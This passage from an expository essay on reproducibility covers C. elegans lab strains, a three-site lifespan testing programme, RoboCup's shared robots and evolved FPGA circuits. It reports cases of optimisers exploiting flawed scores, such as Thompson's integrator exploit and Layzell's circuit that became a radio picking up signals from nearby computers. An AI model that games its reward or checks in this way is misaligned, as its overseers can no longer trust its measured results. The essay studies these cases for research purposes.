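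The mutation in *npr-1* could have spread through N2 by chance, so Weber and colleagues tested whether ordinary laboratory practice favours it. They crossed N2 with the Hawaiian strain, mixed the descendants for ten generations and started 1,000 separate lines. For nine more generations, they moved one worm per line to a fresh dish without knowing which version it carried. By chance, each version should have ended up in about half the lines, but 86 percent of the 978 surviving lines ended up with N2's version. At a marker further along the same chromosome, only 46 percent had N2's version, so selection acted on or very near *npr-1*.

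Why it did so is uncertain. Worms with N2's version do not burrow into the agar, and technicians may also find a lone worm easier to lift with a wire pick than one in a clump. N2 also lays 96 percent of its eggs within two days, compared with 78 percent for LSJ1, which makes sense if technicians usually start new dishes with the earliest offspring. The technicians did not intend to breed a fast, solitary worm. Robotics laboratories could similarly adapt their algorithms to a shared machine without intending to, by keeping whatever settings work on it.

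*A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* links N2's version of the receptor to many aspects of growth and physiology, beyond the behaviour that first drew attention to it. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* reports that N2's versions of *npr-1*, *glb-5* and *nath-10* do not occur in any of more than 200 wild strains with published genomes. Sterken, Snoek and colleagues concluded in *The laboratory domestication of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015) that natural strains represent the species better than N2 does.

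Replacing N2 with one recently collected wild strain would help only partly. *Wild strains reveal natural variation in C. elegans avoidance behaviors* describes tests of hundreds of wild strains with bitter quinine, copper and a detergent. Sensitivity varied about ten- to twentyfold, and a strain's sensitivity to one substance poorly predicted its sensitivity to the others, so no single strain could have represented the species on all three.

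### How long an N2 worm lives

Worms of the same named strain could also differ between laboratories. Gems and Riddle (2000), in *Defining Wild-Type Life Span in Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared six N2 lines that descended from a common ancestor but had been kept in different laboratories. At 20°C, their median adult lifespans ranged from 12.0 to 17.0 days. Self-fertilization contributes to such differences because, although it makes each stock uniform, it can also spread a new mutation through the whole stock, particularly one that does no harm under laboratory conditions. A mutation that shortens life after egg-laying has little effect on reproduction, although the two shortest-lived lines were also less fertile.

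Gems and Riddle used two tests to decide which line was closest to the original. Seven wild strains resembled only the longest-lived N2 line. In crosses between N2 lines, short life was recessive, meaning that one normal copy of a gene prevented it. This suggested that the short-lived lines had lost the function of some gene. Gems and Riddle concluded that the longest-lived line, the stock with males that the *Caenorhabditis* Genetics Center distributed, best resembled the original N2.

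Later work found that the male stock, which had looked the most authentic, was also a mutant. Its hermaphrodites have a median lifespan 11 percent longer than those from the hermaphrodite-only stock that the centre also distributes. *A fln-2 mutation affects lethal pathology and lifespan in C. elegans* attributes the difference to a mutation in the male stock that reduces early deaths from infection of the throat. Laboratories had used both stocks as "wild type", so a researcher who compared a mutant from one background with controls from the other could have mistaken a difference between the stocks for the effect of a gene.

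Laboratories can undo decades of drift by returning to frozen stock. The centre now supplies an "Ancestral" N2 that derives from worms frozen in 1969 and is probably fewer than six generations removed from them, according to *Life‐History, Stress‐Resistance, and Transcriptomic Variation Among a Mexican Caenorhabditis elegans Isolate*. This stock still differs from the original Bristol worm, because N2 had acquired its version of *npr-1* before anyone froze it.

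### Three laboratories learn to run the same experiment

Some of the field's most stubborn disagreements were also about lifespan. One laboratory would report that a chemical made worms live longer, and another would fail to confirm it. In 2013 the US National Institute on Aging started the *Caenorhabditis* Intervention Testing Program to test such chemicals in parallel at the Buck Institute in California, Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Oregon. It followed the example of a three-site programme with mice.

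In the basic experiment, a technician puts worms of the same age on a dish with bacteria and a chemical, prods them with a platinum wire every day or two, and counts those that do not respond as dead. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) describes how the three laboratories needed nearly two years to make their results agree, even though the experiment is simple. They had prepared dishes, grown bacteria and handled animals differently. They had to agree on when to count a worm as dead, and they began to buy agar from the same production lot, use one model of incubator at 20°C and 80 percent humidity, and sterilize their materials in the same way.

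Some of the disagreement came from record-keeping. The laboratories recorded the day of death in slightly different ways, which could make worms seem to live longer at one site than at another. They also wrote dates and strain names differently. A central database solved these problems by checking entries as technicians made them. One laboratory froze worms for all three, and each site regularly thawed fresh stock and excluded worms whose recent ancestors had starved. The scientists still talk every week to keep their procedures consistent.

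Many laboratories give worms a drug called FUdR to stop them from reproducing, so that offspring do not swamp the animals under study, but the drug can change the results. Brown University (2016) reported that it made no difference to the lifespan of unstressed worms. When the worms were also exposed to a modest amount of salt, those without the drug lived only half as long as those with it. Two laboratories that differed only in their use of FUdR could therefore get matching results until they added salt. The three-site programme uses a low dose and later retests successful chemicals without the drug.

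### Where the remaining variation came from

*Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) reported the programme's first large results. The team began with 22 strains from three species, *C. elegans*, *C. briggsae* and *C. tropicalis*, whose combined genetic differences are comparable to those between mice and humans. Each laboratory ran three separate trials of every strain, with at least 105 worms on three dishes per trial. They then tested ten chemicals on six of the strains, three of *C. elegans* and three of *C. briggsae*.

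A statistical model divided the variation in lifespan among its possible sources. If worms lived longer on average in Oregon than at Rutgers, that difference would count as variation among laboratories. If only one strain lived longer in Oregon, the difference would count as that strain's response to a specific laboratory. The table gives each source's percentage of the total variation.

| Source of variation | 22 strains, no chemicals | Six strains, ten chemicals |
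|---|---|---|
| Species, strains and their responses to chemicals | 19.7 | 44.9 |
| Average differences among laboratories | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Responses specific to a laboratory | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Experimenters, trials and dishes within a laboratory | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Individual worms | 57.4 | 44.4 |

The zeros are impressive, but Lucanic and colleagues chose the six strains partly because their lifespans differed widely, which enlarges the genetic share of the total and shrinks the others. Leaving genetics out removes this effect. Responses specific to a laboratory then account for 7.5 of the remaining 80.3 points (about 9 percent) without chemicals and 1.0 of 55.1 (about 2 percent) with them. These shares are still small, so the agreement among laboratories did not depend on the choice of strains.

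The larger problem was that a laboratory often failed to repeat its own results. When it ran the same test a month later, the result could differ from the first by as much as one species differs from another. The three sites ran 25 lifespan tests on the *C. briggsae* strain HK104. The worms were short-lived in 13 tests and long-lived in 12, with a gap between the two groups, so hardly any batch had a lifespan near the overall average. Lucanic and colleagues found no sign that the person, site, reagents or overall temperature caused the difference, and they suggest that the worms may switch between two physiological states in response to some unknown cue.

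This affects how a laboratory should spend its effort. In the tests without chemicals, differences among trials made up 9.3 percent of the variation, differences among dishes 6.1 percent and differences among individual worms 57.4 percent. For one strain in one trial, with 105 worms on three dishes, the uncertainty of the average (its variance, on the same scale) is therefore about

9.3 + 6.1/3 + 57.4/105 ≈ 11.9.

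Doubling the number of worms on the same three dishes lowers this only to about 11.6. Running a second trial on another date, with another 105 worms, halves it to about 5.9. Testing many more worms on one day would give a precise estimate of that day's result. In robotics, testing one trained policy twice as often is like adding worms to the dishes, while retraining it from scratch on another day is like running a new trial.

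The pattern held as the programme grew. Driscoll and colleagues pooled its published tests of chemicals, which covered more than 230,000 worms. Differences associated with laboratories made up 2 percent of the variation in lifespan, differences between repeated trials within a laboratory about 15 percent, and genetics about 25 percent. Most of the rest came from individual worms, which do not all die on the same day even when they have the same genes and live in the same dish.

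### Results that repeat and results that generalize

A result repeats if another laboratory obtains it with the same strain and procedure, and it generalizes if it also holds for other strains, species or methods. A result can repeat without generalizing, as with the chemical NP1, which appears to mimic the effects of a restricted diet. NP1 lengthened median lifespan by about 30 percent in all three *C. elegans* strains, most consistently in N2. In *C. briggsae*, it had no significant effect on two strains at the standard dose, and it shortened the life of HK104 by about 30 percent. Lucanic and colleagues suggest that HK104's metabolism may already be close to that of a worm on a restricted diet, so that NP1 pushes it towards starvation.

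Thioflavin T, a dye that stains clumps of protein, did much better. It extended life in five of the six strains at the first dose and in the sixth at a lower one. The benefit had held across laboratories and in two species, but it disappeared when the programme moved its worms to automated scanners, which photograph the dishes every hour. Light from the scanners was affecting the dye, and a blue-light filter restored the benefit. Another chemical, alpha-ketoglutarate, extended life in manual tests but not on the scanners, and Driscoll and colleagues do not know why.

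Some earlier findings did not repeat even in N2. Aspirin, curcumin, quercetin and valproic acid had lengthened its life in published experiments but did not in the programme's tests. The earlier reports may still be right, because the methods sometimes differed. The published valproic acid experiments, for example, treated worms from conception, while the programme treated only adults. Lucanic and colleagues did not test each part of their protocol separately and do not present it as the best one. They warn that if a whole field followed one set of methods, it could miss discoveries that come from varying them.

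By December 2024 the programme had tested 77 chemicals. Driscoll and colleagues list 12 that lengthened median lifespan by at least 20 percent in one or more strains and worked across several strains and laboratories. Most of the 12 work best in *C. elegans*, which is unsurprising, since the programme often chose chemicals because they had already worked in N2. All-trans-retinoic acid, an acne treatment, lengthened life in three *C. elegans* strains but in none of the three *C. briggsae* or three *C. tropicalis* strains. The diabetes drug metformin extended life in *C. elegans* but not in *C. briggsae*, and was mildly harmful to *C. tropicalis*.

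Researchers hope that a chemical that works in very different worms acts on biology that mammals share. Five of the 12 chemicals have also lengthened life in mice, and nobody has reported testing the other seven in mice. Driscoll and colleagues infer that at least 40 percent of the programme's successes also work in mice. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because their count includes any significant benefit, even in only one sex, and failures in mice may have gone unpublished.

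All three laboratories tested the same varied set of strains, so they could check both whether a result repeats and whether it generalizes. If they had used only N2, they would have agreed that NP1 lengthens a worm's life, and however many more trials they ran, they would not have learned that it shortens the life of HK104.

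## RoboCup teams on identical robots

Roboticists have shared standard robots since the late 1990s, mostly to play football. For more than 25 years, one of the football leagues at RoboCup, an annual robot competition, required every team to use the same model of robot, which let teams compare their results directly. The teams had to switch to a new model twice, so the league's history also shows how much research carries over to new hardware.

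### A league with one permitted robot

Sony offered RoboCup its dog-like Aibo in 1997, and three universities demonstrated it at the 1998 competition. A regular league soon followed. According to RoboCup, the league's research focuses on algorithms for fully autonomous robots. Teams could not install better motors, so any advantage in walking speed came from software. Groups that could not build their own robot could also take part.

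In early 2006 Sony announced that it would stop making the Aibo by the end of March and withdraw from robotics. It promised repairs and spare parts for about seven more years, according to emails posted by the team at Bowdoin College in Maine. RoboCup then chose the Nao, a small two-legged robot from the French company Aldebaran, "at least for two years". Bowdoin's *Four-Legged League Chooses Humanoid Robot, Changes name to Standard Platform League* (2007) gives the planned price as 4,500 euros for one robot or 11,000 for four, before tax. Teams competed with both robots in 2008, and the Nao remained the standard until 2025.

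### How three Aibos learned a faster walk

The Aibo's built-in walk was slow, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their own walks. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) had three Aibos make these adjustments automatically. Kohl and Stone did all the training on physical robots because no accurate simulator of the Aibo existed.

In their gait, each foot moves around a half-ellipse, and diagonally opposite legs move together, as in a trot. Twelve numbers define the gait. Three set the height and position of the half-ellipse for the front feet, and three for the back feet. The rest are the length of the half-ellipse, a steering correction, the heights of the front and back of the body, the time a foot takes to complete its path, and the fraction of that time it spends on the ground. Each choice of these numbers is a policy, though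 a very simple one that uses the robot's sensors only for small steering corrections.

The proxy reward was forward speed. Each Aibo timed itself as it walked between two landmarks. A gait's score was averaged over three crossings because the timings were noisy.

In each round, a computer generated 15 variants of the current gait. For every one of the twelve numbers in every variant, it chose at random whether to raise the number by a small fixed amount, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone. For any one number, this sorts the variants into three groups of about five. In Kohl and Stone's illustration, the variants with a lower value average 210, those with the old value 220, and those with a higher value 240. The adjustment for that number is

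240 − 210 = 30,

so the next gait has a higher value. If the group with the old value had averaged best, the adjustment would have been zero. The algorithm calculates all twelve adjustments in this way, scales them together to a fixed overall step size and adds them to the current gait. The adjustments estimate the gradient, the direction in which speed rises fastest, which is why the method is called policy gradient. It saves many trials, because all twelve estimates use the same 15 variants. Raising and lowering each number separately would take 24 variants, and each estimate would then rest on only two of them.

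Each round consisted of 45 crossings and took about seven and a half minutes. After 23 rounds, or 1,035 crossings in about three hours, the Aibos could walk at 291 ± 3 millimetres per second. The only human help they needed was battery changes. The best gait kept each foot on the ground 43 percent of the time, although Kohl and Stone had assumed that 50 percent would be ideal.

The result depended heavily on the starting gait. Random gaits led to violent movements and frequent mechanical failures, so Kohl and Stone abandoned them and started from gaits that were already reasonably safe. The failures are evidence of unsafe exploration on a physical robot, but Kohl and Stone did not count them or say which parts broke. A slightly tuned gait improved too slowly and reached only 186 mm/s, while a finely tuned one reached 260 mm/s. The 291 mm/s result came from a gait that a person had tuned only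 roughly.

### What rival teams' speeds added

A second paper on the same work, Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, includes a faster gait that a rival team had learned at about the same time. The two papers together give these speeds:

| Team | Method | Speed (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | By hand | 200 |
| German Team | By hand | 230 |
| UT Austin (Kohl and Stone's team) | By hand | 245 |
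| New South Wales | By hand | 254 |
| New South Wales | Learned | 270 |
| UT Austin | Learned | 291 |
| Newcastle, Australia | Learned | 296 |

Three other teams with the same robot and every reason to make it fast had reached only 200 to 254 by hand, so the Austin team's learned gait, at 291, was better than skilled people had managed. Without those teams' speeds, the improvement from 245 to 291 could have meant only that the Austin team was bad at tuning gaits by hand. The comparison also corrected the abstract of Kohl and Stone's first paper, which called the gait faster than any previously known for the Aibo.

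The speeds do not show which learning algorithm was best. Newcastle got the highest speed in the table with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates successful gaits. When Kohl and Stone tried a genetic algorithm with their own walking software, it did fairly poorly. The teams had written their software separately, and their robots walked on different floors. Kohl and Stone found it too difficult to transfer another team's code to see how much the software mattered.

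Kohl and Stone could at least compare algorithms on their own robots, and they ran four of them twice each. The policy gradient algorithm and a simpler method, which adopted the best variant in each round, both beat the best hand-tuned gait. The two more sophisticated algorithms did worse at first, but one of them caught up after Kohl and Stone made it search more widely. Two runs each are too few to rank algorithms whose results are close.

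The robots themselves may also have contributed to the differences in speed. Kohl and Stone noted that Aibos were identical in theory but that wear could make them differ significantly. Spreading the trials over three robots kept the gait from becoming specialized to one of them, but it may have added noise, since a good gait would have scored badly on a worn robot. Kohl and Stone suggested that fine-tuning the gait for each Aibo might make it faster still, but they published no speeds for individual robots. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the 5 mm/s gap between Austin and Newcastle is larger than the gap between two Aibos in the same laboratory.

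### What speed left out

All the teams in the table were trying to increase walking speed, so comparing their results could not reveal what was wrong with using speed as the measure. Fast gaits shook the Aibo's head, which held its camera. Saggar, D'Silva and colleagues (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of Stable Quadruped Locomotion*, knew of no earlier work that had trained a gait for anything except speed. They used a newer Aibo model and changed the reward to also penalize shaking and gaits that made a landmark appear tilted or far from the centre of the camera image.

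The gait trained only for speed reached 340 mm/s, compared with 259 mm/s for the steadier one. But with the fast gait the robot correctly recognized 0.33 of objects, averaged over four runs, compared with 0.46 with the steady gait. The rate of false recognitions was also higher with the fast gait, at 0.052 compared with 0.028. Speed was a flawed proxy for playing well, because a robot that cannot find the ball gains little from walking fast.

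The evidence does not justify calling the fast gait an exploit. Saggar and colleagues did not measure how either gait would affect goals scored or matches won, and they suggested using the steady gait only when losing sight of the ball would be a serious problem, such as near the opponent's goal.

The people who wrote the teams' software also engaged in specification gaming with the rules of the football itself. The league's organizers wanted passing and teamwork, but a Nao could kick the ball the full length of the field, so teams often shot from wherever they were. The organizers responded with a penalty. If such a shot went out of play, the ball was placed one metre behind the robot that had kicked it.

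### Chess and racing fruit flies

Computer chess is an older warning about using competitions for research. Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician, defended his use of scarce computer time for chess at a Moscow physics institute by calling chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, recalled that this was probably in 1966, while Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, dates it to 1965. Kronrod eventually lost the directorship of the institute after physicists complained.

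John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the comparison but thought that chess programmers had failed to live up to it. In 1989 he complained that most of them were sportsmen or businessmen with little interest in publishing how their programs worked. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies."

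Ensmenger explains how tournaments led to this. Most chess programs relied on minimax, which looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and assumes each player will choose their best move. It was easy to program and played better on faster computers. The alternative was to examine only the most promising moves, as people do. Programmers almost completely abandoned that approach after a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions per second, but researchers learned little from it about how people think or how to solve other problems.

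Fruit flies became useful again after gene mapping became routine, because geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory to study how populations vary. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had "no such second act". It arguably got one in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning method to teach itself chess, Go and shogi.

McCarthy's remedy was a tournament that allowed one second per move "on a machine of a single design", so that programmers could not win with more computing power. The RoboCup Standard Platform League already had a similar rule, which kept money and engineering from deciding matches, but one skill still dominated. The two-legged Nao was slow and fell over easily, so a team that reached the ball first and stayed upright could beat teams with better vision or tactics. Many teams adopted the walking software of B-Human, a Bremen team that won 12 of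 the 17 Nao championships between 2008 and 2025, according to the league's results.

Competitions also maintain resources that researchers would otherwise struggle to fund. Ensmenger credits chess tournaments, along with the game's standard notation and numerical ratings, with giving programmers shared data and a clear measure of progress. RoboCup's annual matches gave teams a good reason to keep ageing robots working. B-Human has released its code after every competition since 2008, and its *Open Research Challenge* (2025) reports that at least 35 teams have used some or all of it. New teams could therefore start with a robot that already walked. However, results from 35 teams with related code cannot be counted as 35 independent results, much as the twelve "wild" worm strains that fed alone were really N2 under other names.

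The argument for competitions is strong when it comes to infrastructure, and a study of specification gaming could use the same kind of annual event. But the event would have to reward teams for something other than winning, because a football team has little reason to publish an exploit before the next tournament or to record how often its robots broke during training.

### What survived each change of robot

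The change from the Aibo to the Nao made most work on walking obsolete. The twelve numbers that Kohl and Stone's Aibos had learned were for a four-legged trot, so they were useless on the two-legged Nao. In 2009 the top three Nao teams had each written new walking software. Methods for working out a robot's position on the field carried over much better because they depended less on its legs.

Kohl and Stone's learning procedure also outlasted its result. It needs only a set of adjustable numbers and a score, and Saggar and colleagues used it on the newer Aibo with a different reward. But Kohl and Stone warned that it would probably not work for finding a first stable walk on a two-legged robot, since unstable gaits cause damage. Repeating their original experiment exactly would now require working Aibos of a model that Sony stopped making two decades ago, whereas geneticists can still order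 many old fly strains from stock centres.

The Robot Report says that Aldebaran, the Nao's maker, reportedly filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 and went into receivership in June. It had sold about 20,000 Naos. Maxvision, a company in Shenzhen, bought Aldebaran's main assets in July. Maxtronics, a French company within the Maxvision group, has continued to develop, sell and support the Nao since August.

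The Nao therefore outlasted its maker, but the best teams were already switching to other robots. HTWK Robots (2025), a team from Leipzig, wrote that policies trained in simulation needed faster motors, better sensors and more computing power than the Nao had. The team had started working with the K1, a humanoid from Booster Robotics, in April 2025. In July its K1 team won a championship in a different RoboCup league, while its Nao team lost in the quarter-finals of the Standard Platform League (HTWK Leipzig, 2025).

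In 2026 RoboCup merged the Standard Platform League with its Humanoid League, where teams had been free to build their own robots. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* allows both commercial and self-built robots, so teams no longer have to use the same model. In Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level*, the RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi expected a mix of robots. But DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026) reports that all 16 teams in the division that succeeded the Standard Platform League used the K1. B-Human won again, beating HTWK Robots 6–0 in the final.

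With enough effort, a team can carry over much of its software to a new robot. In 2025 B-Human adapted most of its Nao code to the T1, a larger Booster robot. According to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), the team then dropped support for the Nao and replaced all its code for walking, kicking and standing up with policies trained by reinforcement learning. This was the second time that the code for moving the robot's body had to be replaced. B-Human kept the program that listens for the referee's whistle. That program was trained on sound recorded at 22 kHz and the K1 records at 16 kHz, so B-Human converts the sound before passing it on.

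Training had also shifted from physical robots to simulation. Kohl and Stone had to train on real Aibos, whereas HTWK Robots favoured sim-to-real transfer. B-Human's 2025 release included a routine for standing up that ran only in simulation, because the team did not want to risk damaging its robots. Even a league full of learning robots may therefore provide little evidence of unsafe exploration on physical hardware.

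The teams now depend on Booster about as heavily as they once did on Sony and Aldebaran, although no rule requires it. RoboCup (2026) announced that Booster would draw on a pool of 12 extra K1s to lend up to three to any team that brought two. DFKI reports that many teams also used movements supplied by Booster. If Booster changes those movements, many teams' robots could start behaving differently at once. Publishing a robot's plans so that its users can rebuild it would reduce the risk of losing the hardware, but teams would still need to record which software version produced each result.

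## Evolved circuits that depended on one chip and one room

Nobody can tell how much Kohl and Stone's learned gait depended on the three Aibos that learned it. Electronic circuits are easier to check, because an experimenter can load an exact copy onto another chip of the same model and see whether it still works. From the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell let computer programs rewire physical hardware by trial and error, and scored only the hardware's output. Some of the resulting circuits worked perfectly on only one patch of silicon, and others depended on equipment elsewhere in the room.

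### How Thompson evolved a tone detector

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with internal connections that software can change. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and applies a simple logical function to the signals it receives. A string of 1,800 bits configures all hundred cells, so each string describes a complete circuit.

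The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. One cycle of the tones lasts 1 millisecond or 0.1 milliseconds, while a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

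The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, tested it and gave it a score. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of the current strings, and the top string was expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring.

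Each test consisted of ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, produced one reading per burst. With R₁ for the sum of the five readings at 1 kHz and R₁₀ for the sum at 10 kHz, the score was proportional to

|k₁R₁ − k₂R₁₀|.

The score therefore rose as the average output voltages for the two tones moved apart, regardless of which was higher.

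The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 percent, but Thompson needed that difference to remove an exploit. When he set them equal, a circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned a small score, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, so Thompson adjusted the constants until they scored zero. The fault was in the reward channel, so any chip attached to the same integrator would have been open to the same exploit.

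None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at about generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, the testing alone took

50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 14.5 days.

### Unconnected cells, another corner and another temperature

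To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Several of them had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these badly damaged performance, even though the output of its logical function was not connected to anything.

Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Ordinary digital circuits are largely immune to such effects. Their logic gates are amplifiers, and a clock makes the circuit wait until every gate has settled at 0 or 1, so slight differences in gate speed don't matter. Without a clock, those differences could become part of how the circuit worked.

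Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different ten-by-ten region of the same chip. The string that had scored best in the original corner lost about 7 percent of its score. Another string came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations there, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, the leading string again did worse, but another worked perfectly.

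The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked throughout the range it was exposed to during the search, about ten degrees centred on 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. These temperature changes had shifted the frequency at which the circuit switched between its two outputs.

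The tone detector depended on particular hardware, but it was not specification gaming, because Thompson wanted a circuit that told two tones apart and he got one. It would count as a failure only if he had also wanted it to work on every chip of that type, which the score did not measure. So if a policy exploits a flawed reward on one laboratory's robot but does nothing useful on another laboratory's copy of the same robot, the original exploit may still have been real.

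### One evolved circuit on four modern chips

Moving a circuit across a chip is a mild test, because both regions come from the same piece of silicon. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) ran a harder one decades later, in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. Xilinx had discontinued Thompson's chip soon after his experiments, and chip makers stopped publishing the format of the files that configure their chips. This largely ended such work until outsiders decoded the format for a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40, which Whitley's team used to evolve circuits again.

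They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator, a ring of cells that pass a signal around, onto four chips of the same model. It ran at 9.37, 9.50, 9.54 and 9.91 million cycles per second. The fastest chip was about 6 percent faster than the slowest.

Next they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Even on its original chip, the circuit stopped working when heated to 62°C and recovered after cooling. Units that differ by 6 percent, which an engineer might reasonably ignore, can evidently also differ in ways that ruin a solution tuned to one of them. One evolved circuit copied to three chips does not show how often this happens. Still, it is a good reason not to judge how alike two robots are only by how well they run a standard hand-written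 movement.

The evolved oscillator also had a flaw that may have come from its score. Whitley and colleagues rewarded circuits for producing the right number of pulses in one second, a measure that can't distinguish regular pulses from irregular ones with the same total. The winning circuit got the highest possible score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and the count could later miss the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. Whitley and colleagues suggest the short test as one possible cause, along with the chip's tiny components and the steepness of the score near its maximum. If the score was the cause, a new search on any of the four chips could produce an irregular oscillator, even though this one worked on only one of them.

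*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats Thompson's experiment on a newer chip, an iCE40. It reports a new tone detector, evolved with more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches had managed. As with Kohl and Stone's learning procedure, the method worked on different hardware, but the solution had to be found again.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

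Layzell's experiment is the clearest case of specification gaming among these circuits. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell provided only ten transistors. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

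Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. In preliminary attempts Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore added a reward for a strong output signal, even if the signal was just noise. With a for the strength of the output, f for its average frequency in hertz, and f_min and f_max for the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, the score was

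a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

where k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. The ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and falls as the frequency wanders. If it ranged from 20 to 30 kHz, for example, the circuit would lose a third of this part of its score. For signals at or below 60 Hz, the score was simply a.

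The computer took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each circuit's score depended on 2 milliseconds of output, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

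The circuits had not been given an aerial, so they used the copper tracks of the circuit board, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance. When someone held a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. Bird and Layzell do not say how many circuits became radios. They also report no test with the computers switched off, so the computers are a well-supported but unconfirmed source of the signals.

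This exploit needed both a flaw in the score and radio signals from the computers in the room. The score rewarded the strength of any signal, including noise, and checked for steadiness only very briefly. Removing the computers would have left this flaw in place, and a circuit could have exploited it with some other signal. Sampling for longer, or under varied conditions, would have made the radio signals much less useful even with the computers still there.

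Layzell had anticipated one such signal. He set the 60 Hz limit to keep circuits from earning credit for hum from the mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain. In North America the mains runs at 60 Hz, exactly at his limit, so the same code would have given a laboratory there less protection. Radio signals could also have arisen in any laboratory that copied the experiment, because the computer needed to run the search is a possible transmitter.

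Replacing the transistors in the real oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them from the computer restarted them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think that this order produced an initial condition the circuits needed, such as a stored charge.

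In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope meant to observe them as a path for current, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. A robot's behaviour could similarly come to depend on the extra equipment a laboratory uses to measure the true objective, if that equipment is also present during training.

Bird and Layzell argue that simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit. Nobody would have thought to simulate the computers' radio emissions, and a simulation that did include them would have shown only that this one known signal was exploitable. This is a strong reason to look for exploits on physical machines, though it applies less to robots than to loose transistors. Bird and Layzell identify three conditions for such surprises: the device operates in the physical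 world, its parts have no fixed roles, and they respond to many kinds of stimulus. An assembled robot meets the first condition but largely fails the second, since a policy can't turn a motor cable into an aerial. It partly meets the third, because a camera also records shadows, reflections and flickering lamps.

An example with a complete robot would be more useful, but a possible one from the same year is poorly documented. *Winged robot learns to fly* (Sample, 2002) reported that a winged robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had learned to fly within hours by an evolutionary method. A picture caption mentions the robot's attempts to "cheat the scientists", but that is not enough to show that an exploit occurred.

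### Evolving a circuit on several chips at once

Thompson thought the search itself could remove the dependence on one chip. In his 1997 paper, he planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different production batches, each at its own temperature, with varied supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked under all these conditions. Animal researchers use the same idea and call it heterogenization.

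Thompson later ran a smaller version with five chips, which Gordon and Bentley describe in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*. He listed the conditions that affected the tone detector, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then continued evolving the final population from the first experiment on the five chips, which he kept at the limits of those conditions. The circuits became robust to some degree in four out of five cases, but Gordon and Bentley caution that a circuit was not guaranteed to work under every combination of conditions between the limits.

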